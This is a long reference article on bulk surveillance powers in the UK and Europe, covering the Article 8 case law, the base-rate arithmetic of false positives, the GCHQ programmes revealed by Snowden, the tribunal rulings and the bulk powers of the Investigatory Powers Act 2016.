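# Mass surveillance powers in the UK and Europe, and whether AI-enabled monitoring can be trusted

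## Bulk surveillance, its legal limits and four questions about trust

Bulk surveillance means collecting or holding data about large numbers of people, most of whom the authorities have no reason to suspect, so that officials can search it for the few who are of interest. Britain and several other European states permit it by law. Their intelligence agencies copy data from the cables that carry calls and internet traffic across borders, and some police forces compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The public knew little about what the agencies were doing until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, gave classified files to journalists. Parliaments and courts have been rewriting the rules since then, in Britain chiefly through the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

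Software now does much of the first sorting, flagging, ranking or linking people before any human looks at them. This step is called automated analysis. Whether such monitoring deserves trust depends partly on how well the software works and partly on the law and institutions around it.

### Targeted and bulk collection

Targeted surveillance starts with a suspect. For example, detectives who suspect a man of selling drugs obtain permission to intercept his phone, then listen to his calls. In bulk collection, agencies gather the data first and may then find people of interest in it. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Bulk Surveillance* describes how bulk collection can be used to pick out of a large group the people who fit "patterns of suspicion", who then become candidates for targeted surveillance. Searching in this way for people previously unknown to the agencies is called target discovery.

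*Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), a study for the British government by the barrister David Anderson, gives an everyday example. Police investigating a reported crime can obtain the CCTV footage of a busy street over a given period. A detective who follows one suspected pickpocket down that street learns where he went and whom he met. Footage of the whole afternoon may show him too, but it also shows which of several thousand shoppers went into the clinic, the mosque or the solicitor's office.

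A bulk power is a legal power to collect or hold data about many people, most of them of no intelligence interest. Anderson cites the US National Academy of Sciences, which found a continuum between bulk and targeted collection, with "no bright line" between them. He also notes a narrower usage, common in government, in which a power counts as bulk only if the state acquires the data itself. By that definition, a law that makes phone companies keep every customer's records for officials to query is not a bulk power. The wider sense is better for judging trust, because the customer's records are stored and can be searched either way.

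Anderson objects to calling any of this "mass surveillance". He argues that any proper legal system has safeguards to stop officials searching the stored data indiscriminately, so collecting data in bulk is not the same as watching everybody. During the debates on the 2016 Act, the MP Joanna Cherry preferred the term "suspicionless surveillance", which is harder to dispute.

Only three British agencies may use the four powers that Anderson reviewed. MI5, the Security Service, investigates and disrupts threats to national security, mostly from people inside the UK. MI6, the Secret Intelligence Service, gathers intelligence and runs covert operations around the world. GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, gathers intelligence from communications worldwide and protects the government's networks.

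These agencies use bulk data to investigate known suspects as well as for discovery. An analyst who knows a suspect's email address can enter it as a selector, an identifier that picks matching messages out of the intercepted stream. The result can look much like a phone tap, but it is less complete because the search finds only the messages that happened to travel over the cables the agency was copying.

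### Content and communications data

The content of a communication is what people say or write in it. Communications data covers who communicated, when, where and how. Suppose a woman rings a cancer clinic from a hospital car park for eleven minutes, then her sister for forty, then her employer's personnel office. A recording of the first call would reveal her diagnosis, her questions and her tone of voice. The communications data would reveal the three numbers she rang, the time and length of each call, and the location of her phone. Most people could guess from this data that she had been diagnosed with cancer, even though it contains none of her words.

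The British government's *Communications data code of practice (accessible)* (2025) divides communications data into entity data and events data. Entity data identifies a person or device, such as the subscriber behind a phone number. Events data records something happening at a particular time, such as a call, a phone's location when it connects to the network, or an internet connection. Events data is more intrusive, so access to it needs a police superintendent's authorisation, whereas an inspector can authorise access to entity data in certain circumstances. An email's routing information is communications data, but its subject line is content. Under a small exception introduced in 2024, some details that a customer types into an online form to open or keep an account count as communications data, although they are strictly content.

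Communications data covers much more than telephone bills. Under the *Communications data code of practice (accessible)*, a "telecommunications operator" includes any website owner, and the code's examples include dating sites, food delivery services and online casinos.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a challenge to British interception, judges at the European Court of Human Rights doubted the once-common view that communications data is less sensitive than content. They observed that the content of a message may be encrypted or uninteresting, while the data around it reveals identities, locations and equipment. Collecting this data in bulk is more intrusive, because software can use it to map a person's social circle, movements, browsing and communication habits. Communications data is also easier for software to process than speech, because it is already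 organised into fields that a program can sort and join.

### Two European courts

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg applies EU law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, in the 27 EU member states. A French or German surveillance law can come before either court.

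The UK left the EU in 2020, and with narrow exceptions British courts no longer have to follow rulings made since the end of that year by the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The UK still belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from the EU. In May 2026 the UK and every other Council of Europe member signed the Chisinau Declaration (ILPA, 2026), a political statement on the Convention that does not bind the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

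The future of British membership of the European Convention on Human Rights is now a party issue. In November, the journalist Josh Self (2026) reported in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR* that the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, had told her party's candidates they must commit to leaving. Two months earlier, a Labour cabinet minister had promised to "stand by" the Convention, according to Self (2026) in *Chris Bryant*. The UK Parliament's *European Convention on Human Rights (Notification of Withdrawal) Bill* (2026), proposed by a Conservative backbencher, would empower the prime minister to give notice under Article 58, which sets a six-month wait before departure. Leaving would remove the outside court that tests British surveillance statutes, but would not repeal any of them.

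### The Article 8 test

Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A state may interfere with this right only if the interference is in accordance with the law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, the interference must be proportionate, meaning that the intrusion must not outweigh what it achieves.

Judges first ask whether there is an interference at all. In *Big Brother Watch* the British government argued that the only meaningful interference came when an analyst's search selected a message for examination. The judges ruled that merely storing data about someone's private life interferes with the right, even if it is in coded form that only a few people could read. They accepted that the seriousness varies: copying a message and discarding it at once is a slight interference, automated searching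 is more serious, and the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst studies a particular person. This partly settles the argument over "mass surveillance". Anderson is right that collecting is not the same as reading, but the Strasbourg court already requires a justification for collecting.

"In accordance with the law" asks for more than a statute somewhere on the books. People must be able to find the law and foresee its effects, and "foreseeable" has a special meaning when the surveillance is secret. It cannot mean that a burglar may learn from the statute book that the police will tap his phone on Tuesday. He and everyone else are entitled to rules clear enough to show in what circumstances, and on what conditions, the authorities may act, and how much discretion officials have. For criminal investigations the court had long required the law to cover six points:

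- the offences that can justify interception
- the categories of people liable to it
- a limit on how long it lasts
- the procedure for examining, using and storing the material
- the precautions for passing it to others
- the circumstances in which officials may or must erase it

Whether a state had a legitimate aim rarely decides a surveillance case. Article 8 contains a closed list of aims, including national security, public safety and the prevention of crime, and the European Court of Human Rights invariably accepts that fighting terrorism falls within it, according to *Surveillance measures*, a summary by the court's registry.

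Most of the argument is about necessity. National authorities have wide latitude in how they protect national security, and the judges in *Big Brother Watch* held that this covers the decision to run bulk interception. They also warned that secret surveillance can destroy democracy in the name of defending it, so they closely examine the safeguards against abuse: who authorises the surveillance, who supervises it, and what a person can do about it afterwards. They often consider legality and necessity together, because a law without proper safeguards fails both tests.

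### Four questions

Ten cases, from cable interception to face-scanning cameras, are hard to compare without a common measure, so this reference applies the same four questions to each. The questions are its own, and no court or statute uses them in this form.

1. Is the tool accurate? How many of the people it is looking for does it find, and how many others does it wrongly flag?
2. Does the law limit its use? Are there published rules on who may use it, on whom, for what purpose and for how long?
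3. Can outsiders check it? Does somebody independent of the users have the access, the skill and the power to find faults and stop them?
4. Can a wronged person get a remedy? Can she find out, complain to a body that can decide the matter, and have the damage put right?

The questions about law, checking and remedy are based on the Article 8 cases, but the question about accuracy has much less basis in them. Accuracy can affect proportionality, since a tool that mostly flags the wrong people achieves little relative to its intrusion, but none of the court's six points concerns whether a search picks out the right people. A statute could satisfy all six and still authorise software that performs barely better than chance. A facial recognition camera that never misidentifies anyone can also be used in a public square without an adequate law to authorise it.

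Evidence on one question is easily mistaken for evidence on another. In Anderson's review, for example, his team studied some 60 detailed case studies from the agencies, questioned about 85 intelligence officials, and found a proven operational case for three of the four bulk powers. The government had not asked him whether the powers were proportionate or the safeguards adequate, and he was careful to give no view on either. A case study of a successful operation also does not provide a false positive rate on its own, because it shows that a search found somebody worth finding but not how many other people came up in the same search.

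Because surveillance is secret, it can also be checked without the people it affects getting a remedy. While surveillance continues, any review has to take place without the target's knowledge, so the European Court of Human Rights considers it desirable in principle for a judge to supervise it. Once surveillance has ended, the court sees two routes to a court hearing. Either the authorities tell the person what they did, or a tribunal hears anyone who suspects surveillance, without requiring proof or notification. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an effective remedy, which the court interprets here as one that is "as effective as can be" given the secrecy. This standard is realistic but forgiving. An inspector may find an error in the logs and have the agency correct it, while the woman whose travel it disrupted never hears of it. A tribunal open to everyone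 does little for her if she doesn't know she has grounds for complaint.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A tool with a tiny error rate can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags, so judging its accuracy takes some arithmetic. The share of flagged people who are real targets depends on three quantities. Prevalence, p, is the share of people scanned who are real targets. The detection rate, d, is the share of those targets that the tool flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of everyone else that it flags.

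Scan N people. Of these, N × p are targets, and the tool flags N × p × d of them. The remaining N × (1 − p) are not targets, and it flags N × (1 − p) × f of those. Divide the true flags by all the flags, and N cancels:

share of flagged people who are real targets = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem. In an invented example, an agency scans 10 million people, 100 of whom are targets, with a tool that has a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate. It flags 90 of the targets and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 people, or about 10,000. So 90 of the roughly 10,090 people flagged are targets, which is 0.9%, or about one in 112. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the tool as 99.9% accurate, because it gives the right answer for 99.9% of the people scanned.

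Better detection would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. If the tool caught all 100 targets, the share would still be only about one in 101. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to one in 12. For half of the flags to be correct, the tool could flag no more than about nine in every million innocent people.

Prevalence matters just as much, and it depends on who is scanned rather than on the tool. If the same software scans 10,000 people of whom 50 are targets, perhaps the known contacts of a smuggling ring, it produces 45 true flags and about 10 false ones, so about four in five flags are right. In a laboratory test where half the subjects are targets, 99.9% of its flags would be right. A test result therefore means little unless we know whom the police or the agency will scan. The problem is greatest in target discovery, where the pool is huge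 and targets are rare. It hardly affects a search for one known email address, although the address may belong to the wrong person.

In real operations, staff can usually only guess two of the three quantities. They can follow up flags and count the false ones, but they seldom know how many targets the tool missed or how many there were to begin with.

Repeated scanning also makes false flags harder to estimate. If the agency in the example scanned everyone daily and each day's errors fell at random, about 31% of innocent people, some three million, would be flagged at least once in a year. Real errors are less random, because a face or calling pattern that resembles a target's today will probably still resemble it tomorrow. As a result, fewer people are flagged, but the same people are flagged repeatedly.

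The invented tool can still be useful. It narrows 10 million people to about 10,000, each of whom is 900 times as likely to be a target as someone picked at random from the 10 million. If an analyst then spends an hour on each flag and discards the mistakes, the checks take around six years of one person's working time and intrude modestly on each of the 10,000 people. If officers instead stop and search everyone flagged, they stop about 111 innocent people for each real target.

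## What the Snowden files showed about GCHQ

Most of what the public knows about GCHQ's bulk collection before 2013 comes from the files Snowden copied: slides, minutes, policy notes and internal web pages that staff wrote for one another. The British government says he took at least 58,000 highly classified UK documents. Anderson examined the allegations in an earlier review of surveillance law, published in 2015. In its *Practice* chapter, he pointed out that only a tiny and possibly unrepresentative share of the files had become public, which left their completeness and truth uncertain. The government would neither confirm nor deny any of the allegations except those about Prism, an American programme that the US government had already acknowledged. Apart from what officials later admitted, the evidence therefore consists of GCHQ's internal documents.

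### Tempora

The Guardian disclosed Tempora, GCHQ's system for storing and searching cable traffic, on 21 June 2013. The most detailed account, an internal page from May 2012 (GCHQ, 2012), came out a year later. It described Tempora as an "internet buffer", a temporary store that let analysts search traffic after it had passed. The page and other files published by The Intercept (2015) show how the data moved.

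1. GCHQ tapped fibre-optic cables. A cable carries many separate channels, known as bearers, and the agency could not process them all. In 2010 staff wrote that they could survey most of some 1,600 cables crossing the UK and switch the most valuable into their processing systems.
2. Software filtered each channel by broad type. It kept web pages, email, social media, chat and internet phone calls, and threw away bulky traffic of little interest, such as file-sharing downloads. It usually kept about 30% of what was on the channel.
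3. Tempora stored the complete sessions, content included, for three working days. It stored the metadata, roughly what British law calls communications data, for 30 days.
4. Analysts searched the store with XKeyscore, a program from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They could type in a selector such as an email address, or look for something vaguer.
5. Tempora forwarded material to other systems, where it could outlast the buffer. GCHQ also used the results to prepare hacking operations.

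The buffer let analysts read messages sent before GCHQ had heard of the sender. An analyst who learned a suspect's email address on a Thursday could read what he had sent that Tuesday. This required GCHQ to keep Tuesday's messages from everyone else on the same channels too.

In *The Snowden Allegations*, an annex to his 2015 review, Anderson described software that applied search terms to the filtered traffic and entered the hits into Tempora, along with other data chosen by type of technology or block of internet addresses. The GCHQ page, however, does not mention search terms at this stage and describes "loose categories of traffic" going into the store for analysts to query afterwards. Tempora could hold messages that matched no search term on either account, but it held far more of them on the page's account.

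Reports of the scale of GCHQ's surveillance draw on several documents, and a 2013 news agency story carried by Rappler adds figures from files that only The Guardian had seen.

| What GCHQ reportedly handled | When | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.1 trillion metadata records in one store | August 2007 to March 2009 | GCHQ documents published by The Intercept |
| Access to cables carrying 25% of all internet traffic | 2010 | A GCHQ document quoted by The Intercept |
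| 46 ten-gigabit links feeding Tempora, open to over 300 GCHQ and about 250 NSA analysts | May 2012 | GCHQ's internal page |
| More than 40 billion pieces of content a day in Tempora | September 2012 | A top-secret memo quoted by The Intercept |
| About 50 billion metadata records a day | 2012 | GCHQ documents published by The Intercept |
| 600 million "telephone events" a day, and taps on more than 200 cables | 2012 | Documents seen by The Guardian, as Rappler reported |

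These figures count different things, and nobody has explained what GCHQ counted as a "piece of content". Press reports and Anderson's annex refer to 46 cables, but the GCHQ page lists 46 links of ten gigabits per second, spread over three processing centres, and one cable can carry many such links. If all 46 links had run at full capacity, 30% of their traffic would have been about 1.5 million gigabytes a day. That was still a small part of what GCHQ could reach, since the agency aimed to put the best 7.5% of its access into Tempora.

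Much of this traffic was British. Joss Wright of the Oxford Internet Institute told The Intercept that a message from his computer to his wife's in the next room might travel through the US and France. A tap on an international cable would pick it up like any foreign message.

### Karma Police

Tempora kept content, but GCHQ also built systems that used only metadata, including Karma Police. *Pull Through Steering Group Minutes* (2015), GCHQ's record of a February 2008 meeting at which officials decided which prototypes to develop, describes the tool's purpose as linking every user visible to GCHQ's taps with every website they visited. An analyst could then look up one person's browsing history, or everyone who had visited a particular site.

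GCHQ's taps on internet cables logged each website visit along with the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. A system called Karma Police sorted the visits by address. An IP address has no name attached, so analysts turned to a second system, Mutant Broth, which held intercepted cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. A cookie from a webmail or social media account may contain a username or email address. If one crossed the cable from the same IP address as the visits, it gave the analyst the visitor's likely identity. Mutant Broth gave access to more than 18 billion cookies and similar identifiers from one six-month period.

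The method can identify only the likely visitor to a site, because a family, an office or an internet café may share one IP address, and providers reassign addresses from one customer to another. The published files contain no figure for how often the identification was wrong.

In 2009 GCHQ tried Karma Police on people who listened to internet radio, partly to study whether extremists were using the stations to spread radical Islamic ideas. The sample covered listeners in 185 countries and held 6.68 million metadata records and 224,000 IP addresses, according to CIO's *British spies cast net to monitor every web surfer, everywhere*. Analysts picked out stations that broadcast recitations from the Quran, then used the system to find the listeners' accounts on Skype, Yahoo and Facebook. They chose one listener in Egypt for "profiling" and recorded his visits to sites including Facebook, YouTube,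 Flickr, a pornography site and a website about Islam.

Listening to the Quran was a very poor clue for target discovery. It is ordinary behaviour for hundreds of millions of people, so almost everyone such a search finds will be innocent, however accurately the software reads the logs. The Intercept did not report that the exercise uncovered any extremist or plot.

The same minutes list other early attempts at automated analysis. Moose Milk was a data-mining algorithm meant to detect "suspicious use of telephone kiosks in the UK". Salty Otter looked for timing patterns across different media, such as a phone call that regularly set off an online chat. Both searched for behaviour rather than a known person, and officials were discussing them in 2008.

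### Optic Nerve

GCHQ's Optic Nerve system saved one image every five minutes from users' Yahoo webcam chats. It began as a prototype in 2008 and was still active in 2012, IBTimes UK reported. GCHQ intercepted the chats of 1.8 million users in one six-month period of 2008, according to The Guardian's figures as given by The Durango Herald. It collected images whether or not a user was a suspect. Its stated reason was that its targets were known to use Yahoo webcams, according to Just Security's *Optic Nerve*, which draws on the leaked files, and it had no technical means of excluding British or American users.

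GCHQ knew that the webcam images it collected from 1.8 million Yahoo users included intimate ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Collects Webcam Images From Yahoo Users* quotes an internal survey that took one image from each of 323 accounts and found 23 of them (7.1%) "undesirable", meaning sexually explicit. If those accounts were typical, taking one image from each of the 1.8 million users would have yielded about 128,000 such images.

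GCHQ also apparently used automated facial recognition on the images to look for new targets and to match Yahoo users with people it was already interested in, according to Engadget's *British spy agency reportedly collected millions of webcam images from Yahoo users* (2014). This combined bulk interception with facial recognition more than a decade before the AI systems now in use.

The press coverage gave no error rate for the matching. Suppose an analyst compared one suspect's face with one picture from each of the 1.8 million accounts, and the software wrongly matched 0.1% of them. The search would return 1,800 strangers, plus the suspect if he used Yahoo. With one false match in 100,000, it would still return 18 strangers. An official might then open these users' private video to check the resemblance.

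### The law behind the programmes

The main legal authority for interception was the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. A warrant under section 8(1) had to name one person or one set of premises, but a warrant under section 8(4) did not. A minister signed the section 8(4) warrant, along with a certificate describing in general terms the material that analysts could examine. The minister had to believe that the interception was proportionate and that it was necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime or, where foreigners' activities were concerned, for the country's economic well-being.

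Section 8(4) was for "external" communications, those with at least one end outside the British Islands. But a warrant also covered any other communications GCHQ had to collect to get the external ones, and on a busy cable there might be many. Section 16 of the Act gave people in Britain some protection after collection, because analysts needed a further ministerial decision before searching the content for someone known to be there.

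That protection did not cover metadata. Under GCHQ's guidance, analysts could search the metadata stores for a British email address or phone number "without further authorization". According to The Intercept, they typed a short justification and clicked a button.

The second authority was section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, which Parliament passed when it privatised British Telecom. It allowed a minister to give phone companies "directions of a general character" in the interests of national security, and to keep them secret. The agencies used it to obtain communications data in bulk directly from the companies, separately from the cable taps.

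Someone who read both statutes in 2008 could not have worked out what GCHQ was doing. Section 94 mentions neither communications data nor surveillance. The 2000 Act shows that a minister may authorise untargeted interception of foreign communications, and a separate chapter covers how public authorities may obtain communications data from phone and internet companies. But nothing in the Act suggests a browsing profile of every visible internet user, let alone a searchable collection of faces. A reader would also have needed to know how internet traffic travels to realise that interception under an "external" warrant could pick up an email between two people in Leeds.

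GCHQ itself was not always sure what the law allowed. It classed the first part of a web address, the name of the site, as metadata, and the full address of a page as content. When the steering group approved further work on Karma Police, it noted that "the legalities with respect to 'content' need to be cleared". Anderson concluded in 2015 that repeated patching had left the 2000 Act "incomprehensible to all but a tiny band of initiates", a verdict the London campaign group Privacy International quoted with approval.

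### The tribunal's rulings

Ten human rights organisations, including Liberty, Privacy International and Amnesty International, brought a case against the agencies in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the UK court that hears complaints about covert surveillance. They challenged the section 8(4) warrants and the agencies' use of data from two American programmes, Prism, which collected data from US internet companies, and Upstream, which collected it from cables.

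The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment in *Liberty v The Government Communications Headquarters & Others* (2014) describes an unusual procedure. Because the government would not confirm the leaks, both sides argued from "assumed facts" about whether the law would allow what GCHQ was alleged to have done. The claimants therefore did not have to prove that anyone had spied on them, which would have been nearly impossible. It also meant that the judgment did not establish how Tempora worked, or even whether it existed.

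After five days of public hearings, the tribunal sat for a day without the claimants to examine the agencies' internal rules, which the government's barrister described as "below the waterline". A neutral lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal presented arguments from the claimants' side. The government then agreed to publish a summary of the rules on American data. The agencies could normally ask the US for raw intercepted messages only if a British warrant already covered the messages but the agencies could not obtain them under it. In exceptional cases they could ask without a warrant, if a minister personally approved and the request was not a deliberate way round the Act. They had never made such a request. Material received from the US came under the same internal rules as GCHQ's own.

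On 5 December 2014 the tribunal upheld the section 8(4) regime. It also upheld the sharing arrangements, apart from one gap in the safeguards for the exceptional requests. The tribunal held that the agencies could comply with Article 8 without publishing their internal rules in full, as long as the public knew the rules existed, had an adequate indication of what they contained, and could rely on proper oversight.

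In *Liberty & Others v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs*, handed down on 6 February 2015, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that the arrangements for receiving Prism and Upstream data from the United States had breached Article 8, on privacy, or Article 10, on freedom of expression, because the public had not been told enough about them. The tribunal found that the arrangements complied once a summary of them was published during the case. As the legal scholar Bernal noted in *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, this was the first complaint against the intelligence services that the tribunal had upheld in its fifteen years.

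The victory was narrow because GCHQ did not have to change how it handled the data. The arrangements had been unlawful because they were secret, and publishing a few paragraphs describing the safeguards made the arrangements lawful. The tribunal itself said these safeguards made arbitrary conduct look less likely, so it is hard to see how hiding them had helped national security. The claimants took their case on section 8(4) to the European Court of Human Rights, which found in 2021 that the regime had breached Article 8.

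The Investigatory Powers Tribunal also checked whether the agencies had mishandled the claimants' own messages. Its *Amended Open Determination* (2015) found in favour of two organisations, which would have had little reason to complain without Snowden's disclosures. GCHQ had kept Amnesty's emails for longer than its rules allowed, and it had selected messages of the Legal Resources Centre in South Africa for examination without following its own procedure. Neither organisation received compensation. The tribunal had at first named an Egyptian group instead of Amnesty, and corrected the mistake the following week.

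### The government's defence

GCHQ told reporters in 2013 that it was "scrupulous" in complying with the law, according to The Courier. Two years later it told The Intercept that its work was authorised, necessary and proportionate, and under rigorous oversight. In July 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers with access to secret material, rejected the allegation that GCHQ had used Prism to get round British law. It had examined the warrants and the selectors for people in the UK whose data GCHQ had requested. The Guardian also reported that Tempora had led to the arrest of several groups planning attacks.

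Ministers and officials also argued that the systems filtered out most traffic and that nobody read most of the rest. The leaked figures support this. If each of the roughly 550 analysts with access to Tempora had opened 1,000 items a day, together they would have seen about one in 73,000 of the 40 billion that arrived daily.

Critics could accept all of this and still object to the collection itself. Privacy International's *GCHQ Tapping into International Fibre Optic Cables, Shares Intel with NSA* called collection on this scale "neither necessary nor proportionate", whoever read the results. Karma Police is the better example for them, because it could assemble a record of someone's religious, political and sexual interests without anyone opening a message. That person would learn the record existed only if something went wrong. Ethan Zuckerman, a media researcher at the Massachusetts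 Institute of Technology, added that people who believe they may be watched think and behave differently, whether or not an analyst is looking.

The claim of rigorous oversight is harder to reconcile with the files. GCHQ audited 10% of its targeting of individuals each year and a random selection of metadata searches every six months. In one document, GCHQ staff wrote that Britain had "a light oversight regime" compared with the US. The parliamentary committee's 2013 inquiry dealt with requests for American data, so its findings do not cover systems such as Karma Police.

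### What the government later admitted

The government made its first admissions in the tribunal. It confirmed that GCHQ had received information collected through Prism, and it published the summary of the rules for requesting more. *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) describes how, over the following cases, the government gradually acknowledged the main powers it had kept secret. In November 2015 it disclosed the bulk collection of communications data under section 94, on the same day it published the draft of what became the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

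Officials now speak openly about bulk interception, but when the Strasbourg court gave judgment in 2021, the government was still neither confirming nor denying an operation called Tempora. Claims about data volumes, how Karma Police worked and Optic Nerve's face-matching come from the leaked files and the journalists who read them. It is unclear what happened to Optic Nerve after 2012, or whether its face searches ever identified anyone GCHQ was looking for.

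The policy of silence has weakened. On 19 November 2026, in a case brought by Apple, the tribunal confirmed against the government's wishes that the home secretary had served the company with a secret notice concerning its encrypted iCloud storage. Keenan and Basri write that no British court or tribunal had previously confirmed the existence of a specific surveillance order. Anderson had no such confirmation when he advised on new legislation in 2015, and he concluded that it was prudent to write the law as though programmes like those in the files existed or might one day exist.

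## The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 and its bulk powers

The Investigatory Powers Act became law on 29 November 2016. It governs interception, hacking and access to communications data, and it gave the agencies' bulk collection a legal basis that anyone can look up. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice had struck down the directive under which phone companies stored their customers' records, and Parliament had passed an emergency law to replace it. Ministers faced a deadline because that law was due to expire at the end of 2016, according to the Home Office's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023).

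Three reviews from 2015 shaped the Act: Anderson's, one by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, and one by a panel convened by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Together they made 198 recommendations, and all three agreed that the powers were still vital. They disagreed about who should authorise warrants. Anderson wanted judges to issue them, and the committee wanted to leave that to ministers. The institute's panel proposed that judges issue warrants in criminal cases and that ministers issue national security warrants, with a judge checking the ministers' decisions. Parliament chose to involve both a minister and a judge in every bulk warrant.

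Most of the powers already existed under other names. GCHQ had long tapped cables under section 8(4) of the 2000 Act, and the agencies had collected phone records under section 94 of the 1984 Act. They had hacked computers under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which refers only to interfering with "property" and "wireless telegraphy". The government first acknowledged the hacking in February 2015, when it published a draft code of practice.

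### What each power allows

| Power | What the state may have collected | Where it comes from | Limits on collecting data about people in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Content of communications and the data around it | Cables and other links, usually with a company's help | The main aim must be communications with at least one end abroad |
| Bulk acquisition | Communications data only | Phone and internet companies, which hand it to an agency | None specific to Britain |
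| Bulk equipment interference (hacking) | Messages, files and technical data | Phones, computers and networks that an agency breaks into | The main aim must be material from or about people abroad |
| Retention notices | Communications data only | Companies, which store it until an official asks for it | None specific to Britain |

The Act also covers bulk personal datasets, the files that agencies hold on large numbers of people. National security must be among the reasons for any bulk warrant to intercept communications, acquire communications data or hack equipment. A minister may also cite the prevention of serious crime or an economic interest relevant to national security.

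Bulk interception continues the cable tapping that Snowden exposed. The Act describes the targeted communications as "overseas-related" rather than "external", but a warrant still covers any others the agency cannot avoid collecting from the same cable, including emails between people in Britain.

Bulk acquisition affects people in Britain more directly, because a company may have to copy the records of all its customers to an agency. An analyst with records from several companies can search for phones that were near two addresses on two particular nights, without having a suspect in mind. The Act gives no special protection under this power to confidential material, such as a lawyer's or journalist's, because, the Home Office explains, the agency never obtains content. A code of practice provides some protection by telling staff to take extra care over sensitive professions. A journalist's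 source still has good reason to worry, since a record that he rang the newspaper may be enough to expose him.

Hacking gets round encryption, because a phone has to display a message to its owner in readable form. Suppose GCHQ knows that the members of a bomb-making cell in a foreign town all use the same obscure app, but not who they are. Under a bulk warrant it could pull technical data from thousands of devices in the town, find the few with the app and read their contents. This is potentially the most intrusive of the powers, since a phone also holds photographs, notes and drafts that its owner never sent. Bulk hacking can also be hard to distinguish from targeted hacking. A targeted warrant can cover everyone in a group or at a location, so some large operations do not need a bulk warrant.

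Under a retention notice, a company must keep specified communications data for up to 12 months, even if it would otherwise have deleted the data. A minister issues the notice and a judge must approve it. Public bodies then apply for particular records, for purposes that include national security, ordinary criminal investigations and saving lives. The Act does not class retention as a bulk power.

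These stored records can include internet connection records, which show what online service a device connected to and when, but not what the user did there, such as which pages they read. A record might show that a phone connected to a domestic violence charity's website at 2.14 one morning. Under the original Act, officials could look up these records only if they already had specific information, such as a suspect's identity, or a particular website and the time of a visit. The Home Office also wanted to use them for target discovery. Anderson (2023), in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, supported the aim but advised limiting this use to the intelligence agencies and to national security and serious crime. Parliament added a version of this power in 2024.

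### From the application to the inspection

If GCHQ wants to copy traffic from a group of cables that link Britain with the Middle East, it applies to a minister, normally the foreign secretary. The application describes the communications GCHQ expects to collect and what it wants them for. The minister must personally decide whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. GCHQ also has to consider whether a less intrusive method could reasonably achieve the same result.

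The warrant then needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, someone who holds or has held senior judicial office. This requirement for both ministerial and judicial approval is called the double lock, and the minister cannot issue a bulk interception warrant without the commissioner's approval. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions using the principles of judicial review, the procedure by which courts check government decisions. While the bill was in Parliament, critics feared that commissioners would therefore have to approve any decision a reasonable minister might have made. In 2018 the commissioners published a notice rejecting such a lenient test. A commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons, and the minister may then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who leads the judicial commissioners, to decide.

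The double lock is a real change from the old law, under which no judge saw a bulk warrant before it took effect. The judge approves tapping the cables for certain purposes but does not see a list of the people whose messages analysts will read. The warrant lasts six months, and renewing it requires both approvals again.

When the traffic arrives, GCHQ's software discards much of it. An analyst who wants to read, look at or listen to any of the rest must "select it for examination". Each selection must be necessary and proportionate and serve one of the operational purposes named in the warrant, and the analyst records why it meets these tests. A judge does not normally approve these searches.

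The rules are stricter for people in the British Islands (the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man). If GCHQ knows that a suspect is in Birmingham, an analyst needs a targeted examination warrant, which requires another double lock, before using his email address to find and read his messages. If a man GCHQ has been following in Turkey flies to Manchester, a senior official can let analysts continue for up to five working days while the agency seeks a warrant.

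This protection applies only if GCHQ knows where the person is, and only to the content of his messages. An analyst can still search the surrounding data for the Birmingham suspect's number without a targeted warrant, much as GCHQ's staff could before 2016. An analyst monitoring the suspect's cousin in Turkey can also read the two men's messages to each other, because the search is for the cousin's messages.

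Afterwards, inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) can examine the analysts' recorded reasons. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 36 at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The inspectors report to the commissioner whose colleagues approved the warrants. The home secretary, who signs MI5's warrants, also sets IPCO's budget. She allocated £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

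### Operational purposes as a limit

Operational purposes are meant to stop analysts from searching the store for anything loosely related to national security. The agency heads keep a list of these purposes. A minister must approve each entry, and can do so only if it is more detailed than the broad grounds in the Act, so "national security" would not qualify. An entry about attacks on Britain by a named terrorist group presumably would, but the list is secret. The prime minister reviews the list every year, and the Intelligence and Security Committee receives a copy every three months.

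IPCO found, however, that in 2024 the agencies relied on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. This was lawful. The Act expressly permits a warrant to specify every purpose on the list, and the commissioners were satisfied that the purposes met the statutory test.

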